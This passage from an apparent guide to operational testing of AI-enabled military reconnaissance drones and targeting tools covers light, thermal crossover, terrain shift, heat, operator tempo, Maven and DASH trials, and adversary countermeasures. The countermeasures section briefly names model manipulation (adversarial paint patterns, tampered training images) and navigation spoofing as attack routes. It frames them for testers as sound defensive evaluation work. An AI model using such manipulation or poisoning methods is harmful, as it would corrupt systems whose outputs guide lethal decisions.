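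In bright light, the sun's angle above the horizon matters more than the light level in lux. A shadow's length is the object's height divided by the tangent of that angle. At 50° north, the noon sun is about 63° high in late June and 17° high in late December, so a truck 2.5 metres tall has a noon shadow just over 1 metre long in June and more than 8 metres long in December. Seen from above, the December shadow is larger than the truck. Software trained on summer footage may treat the shadow as part of the vehicle, or miss a vehicle in the shadow of a building.

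When the drone's camera points towards a low sun, it captures the shaded sides of vehicles and glare from wet roads and windscreens. The same vehicles appear evenly lit when the sun is behind the camera. Two flights at the same hour in opposite directions therefore test the system under different lighting, so testers need to record the camera's direction relative to the sun as well as the time.

### When a truck is as warm as the ground

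An infrared camera shows differences in the heat radiation that reaches it. A parked truck's thin metal panels warm and cool faster than soil, so the truck is usually warmer than the ground by early afternoon and cooler before dawn. Thermal crossover occurs in between, typically once in the morning and once in the evening, when the two look equally warm and the truck fades from the image.

The length of the thermal crossover depends on the weather. On a clear, dry day it may be short, because temperatures change quickly. Cloud, rain and wind reduce the temperature differences between surfaces and can keep contrast low for hours. A running engine usually leaves a visible hot spot, but a truck that has stood with its engine off since the previous day has none. Different parts of a vehicle also cross over at different times, so its outline can break up before it disappears.

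Thermal crossover, when a vehicle and the ground are at about the same temperature, can make the vehicle hard to detect for longer than a camera's sensitivity would suggest, because the ground's temperature varies from place to place. Good infrared cameras can detect differences of less than 0.1°C. But if patches of soil and grass differ from one another by 2°C, a truck that differs from its surroundings by 0.5°C is hard to pick out, however sensitive the camera is. Testers should therefore measure how much the background temperature varies as well as the average difference between the vehicle and the ground.

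Crossover also reverses the contrast between the truck and the ground. In a display that shows heat as white, the truck looks brighter than the ground in the afternoon and darker before dawn. The contrast may be equally strong at both times, but software trained only on afternoon footage may miss a dark truck that a person would spot immediately.

### Why "day" and "night" are too coarse

The table shows conditions for a truck 3 metres tall, parked with its engine off, through one clear day. The sun angles are for a latitude of 35° north at an equinox, with times set so that the sun is highest at 12:00. The light levels are approximate, and the temperature differences are invented but plausible.

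| Time | Label | Sun above horizon | Shadow | Light | Truck compared with ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00, moon down | Night | −24° | None | 0.001 lux | 4°C cooler |
| 07:00 | Day | 12° | 14 m | 15,000 lux | Equal |
| 12:00 | Day | 55° | 2 m | 90,000 lux | 9°C warmer |
| 18:30 | Night | −6° | None | 3 lux | Equal |
| 22:00, moon up | Night | −45° | Faint | 0.2 lux | 3°C cooler |

The labels "day" and "night" suit the daylight camera fairly well and the infrared camera badly. At 07:00 it is day, but the infrared camera can barely distinguish the truck from the ground. It would do better at 22:00. Both cameras work poorly at 18:30, because daylight is fading and the truck and the ground no longer differ in temperature enough to show contrast. A test plan with one session at noon and another at 22:00 would meet a requirement for day and night trials but omit the period around 18:30,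 when conditions are worst.

Testers can avoid this by using the four measured factors that replaced "day and night" in the drone's requirement: light level, sun angle, light contrast and heat contrast. They also need to know the sun's direction relative to the camera, whether the vehicle is warmer or cooler than the ground, and how much the background varies. Clock time is still useful to record because analysts can later combine it with the date and place to work out the positions of the sun and moon.

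Coarse labels also make an average easy to misread. Suppose the drone detects 95% of vehicles by day and 40% by night. If a tenth of the trials take place at night, the overall rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%.

If half of the unit's missions take place at night, the rate it should expect is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%.

If the requirement is 80%, the drone passes whenever fewer than about 27% of the trials are at night. Schedulers could unintentionally determine whether it passes, because night flights need extra crews and safety precautions and are often cut first when testing falls behind schedule.

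The 40% night rate may itself be an average. Suppose the drone finds 65% of vehicles at night when their temperature differs from the ground's by at least 3°C, and 15% when the difference is smaller, and that half of the night trials fell into each group. If the testers had flown only at 22:00, and the difference was always at least 3°C at that hour, they would have measured a night rate of 65%. The average for a unit that flies half its missions at night would then have been exactly 80%, enough to meet the requirement.

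Having few night trials also makes the night detection rate uncertain. If only 20 of 200 trials are at night and the drone finds the vehicle in 8 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the night rate is about 19% to 64%. With 100 night trials and 40 successes, it narrows to about 30% to 50%. Testers can fly more night trials than the mission mix calls for, report the day and night rates separately, and let each unit weight them by its own planned mix of day and night missions.

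### How much a new scene costs

Some of the clearest recent measurements of the effect of unfamiliar scenes come from radar, which provides its own illumination, so differences in daylight are largely ruled out as an explanation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, used a drone-mounted radar to make 194,324 images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, a wood, a sandstone area and an area of bare soil. They did so partly because programs already scored nearly 99% on the older MSTAR images, most of which came from a single grassy site.

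The team trained ten recognition programs to identify the type of vehicle in an image. In the standard test, it used a random 70% of the images for training and the rest for testing. In the extended tests, one condition differed between the training and test images.

| Condition that differs | Training images | Test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random 70% | Remaining 30% | 96.4% |
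| Radar frequency | 9.6 GHz | 14.6 GHz | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | Horizontal | Other combinations | 84.6% |
| Angle below horizontal | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
| Terrain | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and wood | 33.6% |
| Direction from which the radar sees the vehicle | 0° to 60° | 60° to 360° | 29.0% |

The extended tests had smaller training sets, which could explain some of the losses but not most of them. The polarisation test used only modestly more training images than the terrain test (24,361 against 19,584), but its best score was 84.6%, against 33.6% for terrain. Changes in terrain and viewing angle seem much harder for these programs than changes in frequency or polarisation.

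Trees and buildings can block radar waves, so that less of a vehicle shows in the image, and their own echoes can overlap the vehicle's. They can also expose a weakness in what recognition programs learn. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, models may rely on correlations that work within one dataset but do not hold in other conditions. Training on uncluttered ground does little to teach a program which echoes belong to the vehicle.

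SARATR-X had the best score in the standard test, 96.4%, so a buyer who compared standard scores alone would have chosen it. In new terrain its score fell to 19.5%, and in the wood to 2.7%, about what random guessing among 40 types would achieve. HDANet, the hierarchical disentanglement-alignment network from the previous section, scored 89.1% in the standard test but came first in new terrain with 33.6%. It is also trained to separate the vehicle from its background.

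In the test of the angle below the horizontal, accuracy declined gradually, which the averages don't show. The most accurate program, ConvNeXt, scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. For the example drone, this angle changes whenever the pilot climbs or moves closer, so a score from one flying height may not hold at another.

These percentages do not transfer directly to the drone, because telling 40 types of car, bus and truck apart is harder than deciding whether something is a military vehicle, and radar images change more with viewing angle than photographs do. The random split also inflates the 96.4% baseline, because the test images show the same vehicles at the same sites as the training images. The results are strong evidence about terrain and viewing angle, but the experiment did not vary the weather. Liu and colleagues flew mostly between 20:00 and 02:00, in light wind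 and without rain or snow.

Published figures for cameras in bad weather are scarcer. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in aerial and satellite images, identified tanks about half as often in snow as overall. The figure is for older software. Weak contrast, a shortage of snowy training images, or both could have caused the drop.

### What a climate chamber can show

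Long before machine learning, armies had to find out whether equipment would survive heat, cold, dust and damp. American programmes use MIL-STD-810, a Department of Defense standard for environmental engineering and laboratory tests. The 2019 revision, MIL-STD-810H, describes a separate method for each kind of stress:

- For heat, testers put the equipment in a chamber and repeat a daily temperature cycle. The "basic hot" category has air temperatures that peak at 43°C, and the "hot dry" category peaks at 49°C. Equipment in storage may face 71°C, because sunlight heats closed containers well above the surrounding air.
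- For cold, the categories go down to about −32°C, −46°C and −51°C.
- The dust method blows particles smaller than 150 micrometres at the equipment to see whether they get through seals or clog moving parts. A separate procedure uses larger grains of sand.
- One humidity procedure cycles the air between 30°C and 60°C at about 95% relative humidity for at least ten days.

MIL-STD-810 calls for programmes to adapt its test methods and levels to the places where the equipment will go. A claim that a drone is "tested to MIL-STD-810" therefore means little unless it specifies the method, procedure and levels. The maker could have tested the drone for storage at 71°C without ever switching it on above 30°C.

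Even a demanding set of chamber tests provides little information about a model's accuracy. Equipment usually passes if it works as specified and comes out undamaged. During the tests, the drone's camera faces a chamber wall. The dust procedure shows whether dust gets into the camera housing, but not whether the software can recognise a truck through a dust cloud. The chamber also cannot reproduce long shadows, snow-covered fields or thermal crossover.

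Testers can also run the software in the chamber to see how temperature affects it. They could play the same hour of recorded video through the drone's processor at 20°C and at 49°C and compare the outputs. Many processors slow down when hot to avoid damage. If the software drops from 30 frames a second to 10, a vehicle that crosses a gap between trees in two seconds appears in 20 examined frames instead of 60, which gives the same model fewer chances to detect it. This check doesn't cover the camera, which testers would have to point at a heated target through a window in the chamber.

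### Ten days at Fort Irwin

From 20 to 29 July 2026, the US Army used much of its newest equipment in a desert exercise at Fort Irwin, California (U.S. Army, *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, 2026). Nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tried out more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. They faced a resident American regiment that played the enemy and could act freely.

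Servers overheated and batteries ran flat and would not recharge in temperatures near 43°C, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026). The charging failures may have been a safety feature, since many lithium-ion chargers stop when the cells exceed about 45°C, and a battery that has just powered a flight is warmer than the air. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over faulty antennas. Geekweek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, relaying Breaking Defense, identified the overheating devices as Starlink satellite terminals.

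Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew Anduril's Bolt-M drone, told DefenseScoop that it became more likely to overheat the longer it flew. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was speeding up changes to procedures, software and cooling. The commander of a cavalry squadron at the exercise said the Perimeter 8, a hybrid-electric drone with water cooling, worked by day and night. The contrast suggests that cooling design matters a lot, although the two aircraft also differed in size, power source and task.

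Bennett said that a gust could drive the drone into a hillside, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 凤凰网. Scouts from the cavalry squadron sometimes lost their radio links behind ridges higher than those they knew from Colorado. If a ridge 2 kilometres from the antenna stands 200 metres above it, a drone behind the ridge and 4 kilometres from the antenna has to fly at least 400 metres above the antenna to stay in line of sight. The angle from the antenna to the top of the ridge, here about 6°, is a more useful level for a test than "mountainous".

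It is harder to say how much of the disappointing performance came from the environment. Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that soldiers used no more than half of the drones' maximum flight time, to save batteries and avoid losing aircraft. DefenseScoop reported that flights were also shorter because the scouts shared the airspace with the rest of the division and could fly only in limited windows. The opposing force was also jamming the drones' signals. One manufacturer said the operators had had little training on the equipment. The Army kept company staff out of the training area, so the makers could not easily tell a pilot's mistake from an equipment fault.

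The peak temperature is also uncertain. Hürriyet Daily News, citing The Telegraph, gives 50.5°C, while the Wall Street Journal gives about 43°C. The two figures may come from different days, places or instruments. In MIL-STD-810H, 43°C is the peak of the "basic hot" category, and 50.5°C is above even the "hot dry" peak. Overheating at 43°C therefore points to a weakness in ordinary hot weather, but at 50.5°C the drone may have been outside the conditions its maker designed for. A thermometer beside each drone, with readings logged for each flight, would have settled the question.

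The press accounts don't say how many flights were attempted or completed, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They also give no accuracy figures for the drones' AI. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which focused on the exercise's new command network, told DefenseScoop in August that it was still working on the results. For now, the exercise provides good evidence that desert conditions stop equipment from working, but almost none about whether they make a model less accurate.

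A grounded drone can matter more to a unit in the field than a weak model. If heat keeps the example drone on the ground for half of a watch, and vehicles pass at a steady rate, software that marks 90% of the vehicles in view will mark only 45% of those that pass. A test on recorded video would still show 90%, because it includes only the vehicles that were filmed.

Success in one harsh environment does not show that a system will work in others. The Army held the first Project Convergence exercise in 2020 at Yuma, Arizona, where temperatures reached 120°F (49°C). Its commander, Brigadier General Ross Coffman, said that success there meant the Army could succeed "almost anywhere on Earth", according to Defense News' *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020). Experience in Hawaii suggests otherwise. Command Sergeant Major Shaun Curry of the 25th Infantry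 Division said that some drones tested elsewhere did not last in Hawaii's 100°F (38°C) heat and salty air, as quoted in Briefly's *US Army soldiers put drones to the test in the Pacific*. Salt and moisture can corrode electrical contacts that would survive for years in a dry desert. Tests at Yuma or on Hawaii's coast also would not show how long a drone's batteries last at −20°C, or how many vehicles its software finds in snow-covered woods.

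## Tempo: how fast events and decisions come

Even in clear air and cool weather, the drone can fail because too much happens at once. The operator has time to study every box when twenty vehicles are parked in a valley, but only about 6 seconds for each when the same vehicles cross a bridge within two minutes, even with the same light, camera and software.

Tempo is the rate at which events arrive and the time available for each decision. Testers also need to know how long the pace lasts, so a full description has three measurable parts:

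- The arrival rate is the number of events in a given time, such as boxes a minute on the operator's screen.
- The time available is how long a decision stays useful. If a truck will disappear into a wood in 40 seconds, the operator has 40 seconds.
- The duration is how long the pace continues, from a few minutes to several weeks.

The arrival rate and the time available to decide can vary separately. If one truck passes every hour and is visible for 15 seconds, the arrival rate is low but there is very little time to decide. A stack of 500 satellite pictures due tomorrow evening is a high arrival rate with plenty of time.

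The pace of software updates is a scheduling matter for developers and testers, whereas tempo is a condition the system meets in use. An update changes the system itself and may make older test results out of date. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, describes leading AI models as changing every few months, and the Department of Defense manual requires testing to keep up with the model's development.

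### Queues and stale reports

Suppose the operator needs 10 seconds on average to check a box, and so can clear 6 a minute. If boxes came at perfectly even intervals and all took equally long, no queue would form below that rate. But vehicles tend to come in groups and some boxes are harder to judge, so boxes start to wait much earlier. For one operator, a standard formula gives the average wait as

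*W* = *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the average checking time and *u* is the share of the time that the operator is busy. The formula assumes that boxes arrive at random and that checking times vary widely around the average.

| Boxes a minute | Operator busy | Average wait before checking | Distance a truck at 30 km/h covers in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 20 seconds | 170 m |
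| 5 | 83% | 50 seconds | 420 m |
| 5.5 | 92% | 110 seconds | 920 m |
| 6.5 | All the time | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

When the rate rises from 5 to 5.5 boxes a minute, the workload grows by a tenth but the wait more than doubles. At 6.5 a minute, the queue grows by one box every two minutes and reaches 30 after an hour. Testers would see little sign of this in a trial at 4 boxes a minute, so they need some trials close to the limit and some beyond it.

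At 5.5 boxes a minute, a moving truck is almost a kilometre from its marked position before the operator even looks at the box.

### Hurried checks and slow processors

Operators who fall behind can let the queue grow or spend less time on each box. On the 10-hour flight used earlier to score the drone, headquarters received correct reports of 160 of the 200 vehicles and 4 false ones. Suppose a rushed operator confirms 165 of the software's 170 correct boxes, adds none of the vehicles the software missed, and lets 20 false alarms through. The detection rate rises from 80% to 82.5%, but the share of reports that are correct drops from 98% to 89%.

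The software has time limits too. Video at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. If the marking software needs 20 milliseconds a frame plus 1 millisecond for each object it examines, it can keep up with up to 13 objects. With 30 objects in view, each frame takes 50 milliseconds, and the software has to skip a third of the frames or fall further behind.

Software at headquarters can face a much larger load. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported that users of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for finding and managing targets, went through 20 billion tokens a day during this year's American air campaign against Iran. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Usage averaged about 230,000 tokens a second, and peaks were presumably higher. These figures don't measure how long users waited for answers.

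A test of the model alone would miss nearly all of these problems. The test computer reads recorded frames from a file and processes every one, however long that takes. Nobody is waiting for the output, and a box counts as correct however late it appears. The software would score the same 85% at any tempo. Testers can find the timing faults by playing the video at real speed through the drone's own processor, but to find queues and hurried checks they need people at the screens.

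### A thousand targets in a day

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March 2026 that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. If one person spent 10 minutes reviewing each target, 1,000 targets would take 10,000 minutes, so at least seven people would have to review targets without pause for the full 24 hours. The 10 minutes is an assumption, and the number of reviewers needed rises or falls in proportion to it.

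| Pace | One target every | Reviewers needed at 1 minute each | At 10 minutes | At 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 342 a day | 4 minutes | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 1 | 7 | 42 |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 4 | 35 | 209 |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 17 | 167 | 1,000 |

These are the minimum numbers on duty at any one time. Two 12-hour shifts would double them, before any allowance for meals. Seven reviewers would be busy 99% of the time, with almost no spare time to absorb uneven arrivals. If all 1,000 targets arrived in the first 12 hours, the seven could review 504 by then, and the last of the other 496 would wait nearly 12 hours more.

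The figure of 5,000 targets a day comes from people involved with Maven. War on the Rocks attributes it to the programme as a rate of targeting. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, describes it as the number of targets the system can process in a day with language models, up from about 1,000 without them. The figure is therefore safer to read as capacity than as a count of strikes. War on the Rocks attributes the figure of 1,000 an hour to intelligence officials, as a goal for targeting decisions. With seven reviewers, 5,000 targets a day would leave about two minutes per target.

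Caine's figure doesn't show how fast anyone reviewed targets either. He said the strikes followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, so staff may have checked many of them long before the first day. The arithmetic applies in full only when forces have to find, review and strike targets at the same pace, as with mobile missile launchers.

The pace also fell quickly. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) lists about 6,000 targets struck, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) lists more than 11,000. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. After the first day, these totals imply roughly 420 a day up to day 13, 310 a day up to day 29 and 220 a day after that. Al-Monitor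 (2026) reported that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 a day. A test based on this campaign would therefore need both a one-day surge of 1,000 targets and several weeks at a third of that pace, because the two could strain a staff in different ways.

People disagree about whether faster targeting means less checking. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said humans will always make the final decisions, while AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days. According to GZERO Media, Manson thinks the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

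Both could be true, depending on which work the software replaces. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts once spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. At that ratio, software that did all the gathering could make the job 30 times faster without shortening the analysis. But an analyst who has collected the evidence by hand probably knows its weak points better than one who sees it already assembled.

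CSIS also cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This is strong evidence that Maven saves labour, but it doesn't show how many mistakes each group made. Maven's errors left reviewers a great deal to correct. War on the Rocks reports that in 2024, the latest year for which it had public figures, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the same unit's evaluations.

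### Setting the tempo in a trial

The simplest way to vary tempo is a scripted surge. For the drone, testers could run 20-minute blocks at 2, 4, 5.5 and 6.5 boxes a minute, in a different order for each operator. Each block needs the same mix of easy and hard vehicles, because otherwise a bad result in the fastest block might come from harder pictures rather than the tempo.

Forty real trucks are expensive, so testers can add simulated ones. While the real drone is flying, a computer can insert invented tracks (records of an object's position over time) and matching pictures into the operator's display. The inserted objects have to include tractors and delivery vans at a realistic rate, because operators will soon learn to confirm every inserted object if all of them are military vehicles.

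Some effects, such as accumulated fatigue, appear only in tests that run for several days with normal shifts and handovers. Testers can include the same kinds of difficult cases on the first morning and the third night and compare the results.

A broken radio link changes the tempo as well. Suppose boxes arrive at 4 a minute and the link fails for 10 minutes. When it returns, 40 boxes appear at once. An operator who clears 6 a minute while 4 more arrive reduces the backlog by 2 a minute, so catching up takes 20 minutes. The average arrival rate never changed, so a log that contained only the average would not explain the delay. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers combine the live system with simulation partly to study such degraded states safely.

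### What to measure

Response time should run from the moment a vehicle comes into view until the report reaches headquarters, because a delay at any stage makes the report older. Averages hide the worst cases. If 90 reports take 20 seconds and 10 take 10 minutes, the average is 78 seconds, which is not how long any of them took. It helps to give the median, the slowest 5% and the number of reports that arrived too late to use.

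The manual uses "workload" to mean how much work the system can handle, which for the drone would be the number of boxes a minute above which the queue grows without limit. Psychologists use the word to mean the demand on a person. They often measure it with NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate a task for mental demand, time pressure, effort and three other qualities. Testers need both measures, because an operator may keep up with 5.5 boxes a minute for an hour only by working harder than anyone could sustain all night. The manual also calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators.

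The override rate is the share of the software's recommendations that the operator rejects. It means little unless testers know which recommendations were wrong. Suppose the software draws 100 boxes, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong:

| | Right boxes rejected | Wrong boxes rejected | Override rate | Operator's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow block | 2 | 16 | 18% | 6 |
| Fast block | 10 | 8 | 18% | 22 |

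The override rate is the same in both blocks, but the operator's errors almost quadruple. Testers can detect that increase only if they know the true answer for every box, which is easier with planted cases than in free play.

Official guidance on these measures is limited. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems says that its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature. It also leaves out decision aids that take no physical action, a category that would include much of what Maven does.

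### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-known recent trials of people and AI under time pressure are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, software teams built planning tools for air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a fight. The teams compared results with and without the tools in a simulated battle.

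| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible against an object | Baseline | Average decision time cut to a seventh; errors about equal |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all workable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write a full course of action | About 19 minutes; 48% workable | Under a minute; 97% workable for the best tool |

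DASH 1 had the clearest published design. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the battle managers first fought a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Its main result also concerns the decisions of people and software together, which is what a commander would care about. But the crews had more practice by the time they got the software, which may explain some of the improvement. If half the crews had started with the software, analysts could have separated its effect from that of practice.

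DASH 2 shows how a fast tool can shift the backlog to the people who review its output. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). At 30 seconds per solution, one person would need at least 50 hours to read the output of one tool. In practice, software would have to rank the solutions, and the quality of the ranking would then matter more than the number of solutions.

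Planners also need to read the software's output carefully. Major General Robert Claude said the mistakes in DASH 2 were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). A planner could easily miss an error like that in 30 seconds. The Department of War said the software's accuracy was on par with people's, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Researchers collected data on the operators' workload, but the department's account includes no figures.

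The DASH 3 result, 97% against 48%, comes from Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. It compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, so it is weak evidence of how an average tool or the best human team would perform. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, one hour and considerable stress. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, but the company behind the best tool had converted the spreadsheets and text into a form the software could use, and the tool's time of under a minute presumably excludes that work. The experiment covered one of 13 steps in making an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready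 for operational use.

Weather was largely missing too, because the simulation could not fully include it. Staff instead announced closed airfields and delays by hand. The speed results therefore come from a setting that left out much of the kind of detail the software got wrong in DASH 2.

A larger experiment in May 2026, MASH, combined the tools from all three events. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task but could do five or six in that time with the software (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Participants produced more and better plans in the second week. By then they had more practice and the developers had changed the software in response to their comments, so the improvement can't be credited to either one alone.

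### Relying on advice in a hurry

The DASH reports don't record how often people accepted a wrong recommendation because they were short of time. Laboratory studies can test this more directly, since the experimenter knows every correct answer and sets the time limit. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Rieger and Manzey gave volunteers either 9 or 4.5 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage. Some volunteers worked alone, and others had advice from either a more reliable or a less reliable program.

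When the advice came before people inspected the picture, having less time made results worse with or without the program. When it came afterwards, having less time made results worse only for people working alone. In most cases, people working with the program still did worse than the program alone, so adding a person does not guarantee a better result. The order in which people see the picture and the advice can matter as much as how much time they have.

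The drone's operator sees the box and the vehicle together, which is closer to the less favourable arrangement. Testers could try a version that shows the plain video first and the box a few seconds later. This would add time for every vehicle, and the queueing table suggests that a few seconds can matter a lot when the operator is already busy. The result is a good reason to run the trial, but volunteers screening luggage are too different from soldiers looking for tanks for it to predict the outcome reliably.

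Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of 5 seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defensive systems. The minimum is meant to stop operators from approving engagements without judging them. The paper offers no experimental evidence that 5 seconds is enough. If the same minimum applied to target lists, one person could comply with it while approving 5,000 targets in just under seven hours. A trial that gave operators 5, 30 and 120 seconds, with known errors among the targets, would measure how many they caught at each limit.

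### From one hour to several weeks

Good results in a short trial show that a team can work fast and accurately for that long. They are weaker evidence of how the team would perform over a month of operations, and could overstate or understate that performance. People in an experiment know they are being watched, and they can put up with an hour of stress because it will end. But they are also new to the tools, and a unit that used the same software every day might learn where it fails and check those cases more carefully.

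Trust may change as well. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, said that she began as a sceptic and came to trust the software more, although she rated some of its output as only "80% solutions". Her reaction was sensible, but over several weeks growing trust could lead users to stop checking for what the output lacks. A two-week event in which developers sit beside the users would probably not reveal this.

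Rare faults are also likely to be missed in a short trial. If a program freezes on average once in 100 hours of use, the chance that it freezes at least once is about 1% in a one-hour trial and about 51% in a 72-hour trial.

The Iran campaign lasted long enough to provide the missing evidence, but the public figures include only the number of targets struck, not how many the software or its reviewers got wrong. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how the system had performed.

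## Adversary countermeasures

A countermeasure is anything an adversary does to make a system fail. Like haze and heavy traffic, it is an operating condition that makes the drone's work harder, but the adversary creates it with the drone in mind.

Countermeasures fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples for the drone | What suffers first |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment and decoys | Nets, smoke, parking under trees; inflatable tanks | Detection rate; precision |
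| Jamming and spoofing | Radio noise that drowns the link; false satellite-navigation signals | Age of reports; reported positions |
| Cyber intrusion | An intruder in the headquarters network who alters or deletes reports | Potentially anything, including the test records |
| Manipulation of the model | A painted pattern that the software misreads; tampered training images | Detection rate, sometimes for one type of vehicle only |

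A test that measures only the software's detection rate will miss much of the effect of countermeasures. If false navigation signals shift the drone's calculated position by 500 metres, the software still draws a correct box around every vehicle, but headquarters looks for the vehicles in the wrong place.

Decoys can slow an operator down even if he correctly rejects every one. Suppose 20 real vehicles and 60 decoys come into view, and the software marks 17 of the vehicles and 42 of the decoys. Precision is 17 / 59, or 29%. An operator who needs 10 seconds to check each marked object would spend almost 10 minutes on the group, compared with about 3 minutes if the software had marked only the 17 vehicles.

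The distinction between camouflage and manipulation of a model is not sharp, since both can be paint on a truck. Testers can help tell them apart by showing the video to people. Good camouflage hides the truck from people too, but a pattern aimed at the software may leave it obvious to them. If so, an operator who watches the whole picture, and not only the boxes the software draws, can still report the truck.

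### Why an adversary is unlike weather

Unlike the weather, an adversary watches which vehicles a drone finds, works out which it misses, and hides more vehicles in the ways that worked. Suppose the software finds 90% of uncovered vehicles, 70% of those under nets, 60% of those under trees and 20% of those in a new paint scheme. The average of 60% is the right figure for an enemy who picks among the four at random, but no enemy does that. If the enemy has enough paint for every vehicle, the software will find 20% of them.

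Most enemies will fall in between, because the best countermeasure may be scarce. An enemy with paint for 30% of its vehicles and trees for the rest would hold the software to 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%. So testers need the rate for each countermeasure and an estimate of how much of each the enemy can field, and the average of the four rates provides neither.

A list of known threats also goes out of date. Suppose testers try the drone against ten methods in January. By December the enemy has dropped four of them and added five, so the January results cover only 6 of the 11 methods in use. The drone has not changed, and its score may look as good as before.

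Jane Pinelis, then at the Pentagon's AI office, separated natural from hostile changes in the office's tests, according to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023). She used "robustness" for natural changes in the input and "resilience" for hostile action through AI or cyber means. Resilience also included diagnosing an attack and recovering from it. The distinction seems right, because recovery time matters far more against an enemy than in snow. If the enemy changes its methods every four weeks and developers need three weeks to retrain, retest and deliver the software, the drone is up to date for one week in four.

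### The adaptive-adversary requirement

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that select and engage targets on their own and those with partly autonomous functions. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that these weapons work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version mentioned adaptive adversaries but not their countermeasures.

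The 2012 text also required the measures to "ensure" this result. Paul Scharre (2023) of CNAS, a Washington think tank, called the new wording a softer requirement. The softer wording is closer to what testing can deliver, since no finite number of trials can ensure success against an enemy who keeps changing. A bigger weakness is that neither version specifies a numerical level of confidence.

Other parts of the 2023 text give the requirement more force:

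- The definition of "failure" includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys. A programme therefore can't argue that its weapon worked properly until the enemy interfered.
- Tests of AI-enabled weapons have to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data.
- An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs a new one if a modified version will face substantially different countermeasures, to the point of falling outside the earlier approval.

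The last two address the problem of threat lists going out of date, although the third depends on someone noticing that the enemy has changed. Partly for that reason, the directive also provides for monitoring after fielding.

The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) called for an update within 90 days, and for annual reviews because AI capabilities are evolving rapidly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. No replacement appears to have become public by early October 2026, a month after the deadline. Annual reviews could also help the directive keep up with new countermeasures, but adversaries can change theirs in weeks, so testers will still have to make most of the adjustments in test plans.

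### The counter-AI tests
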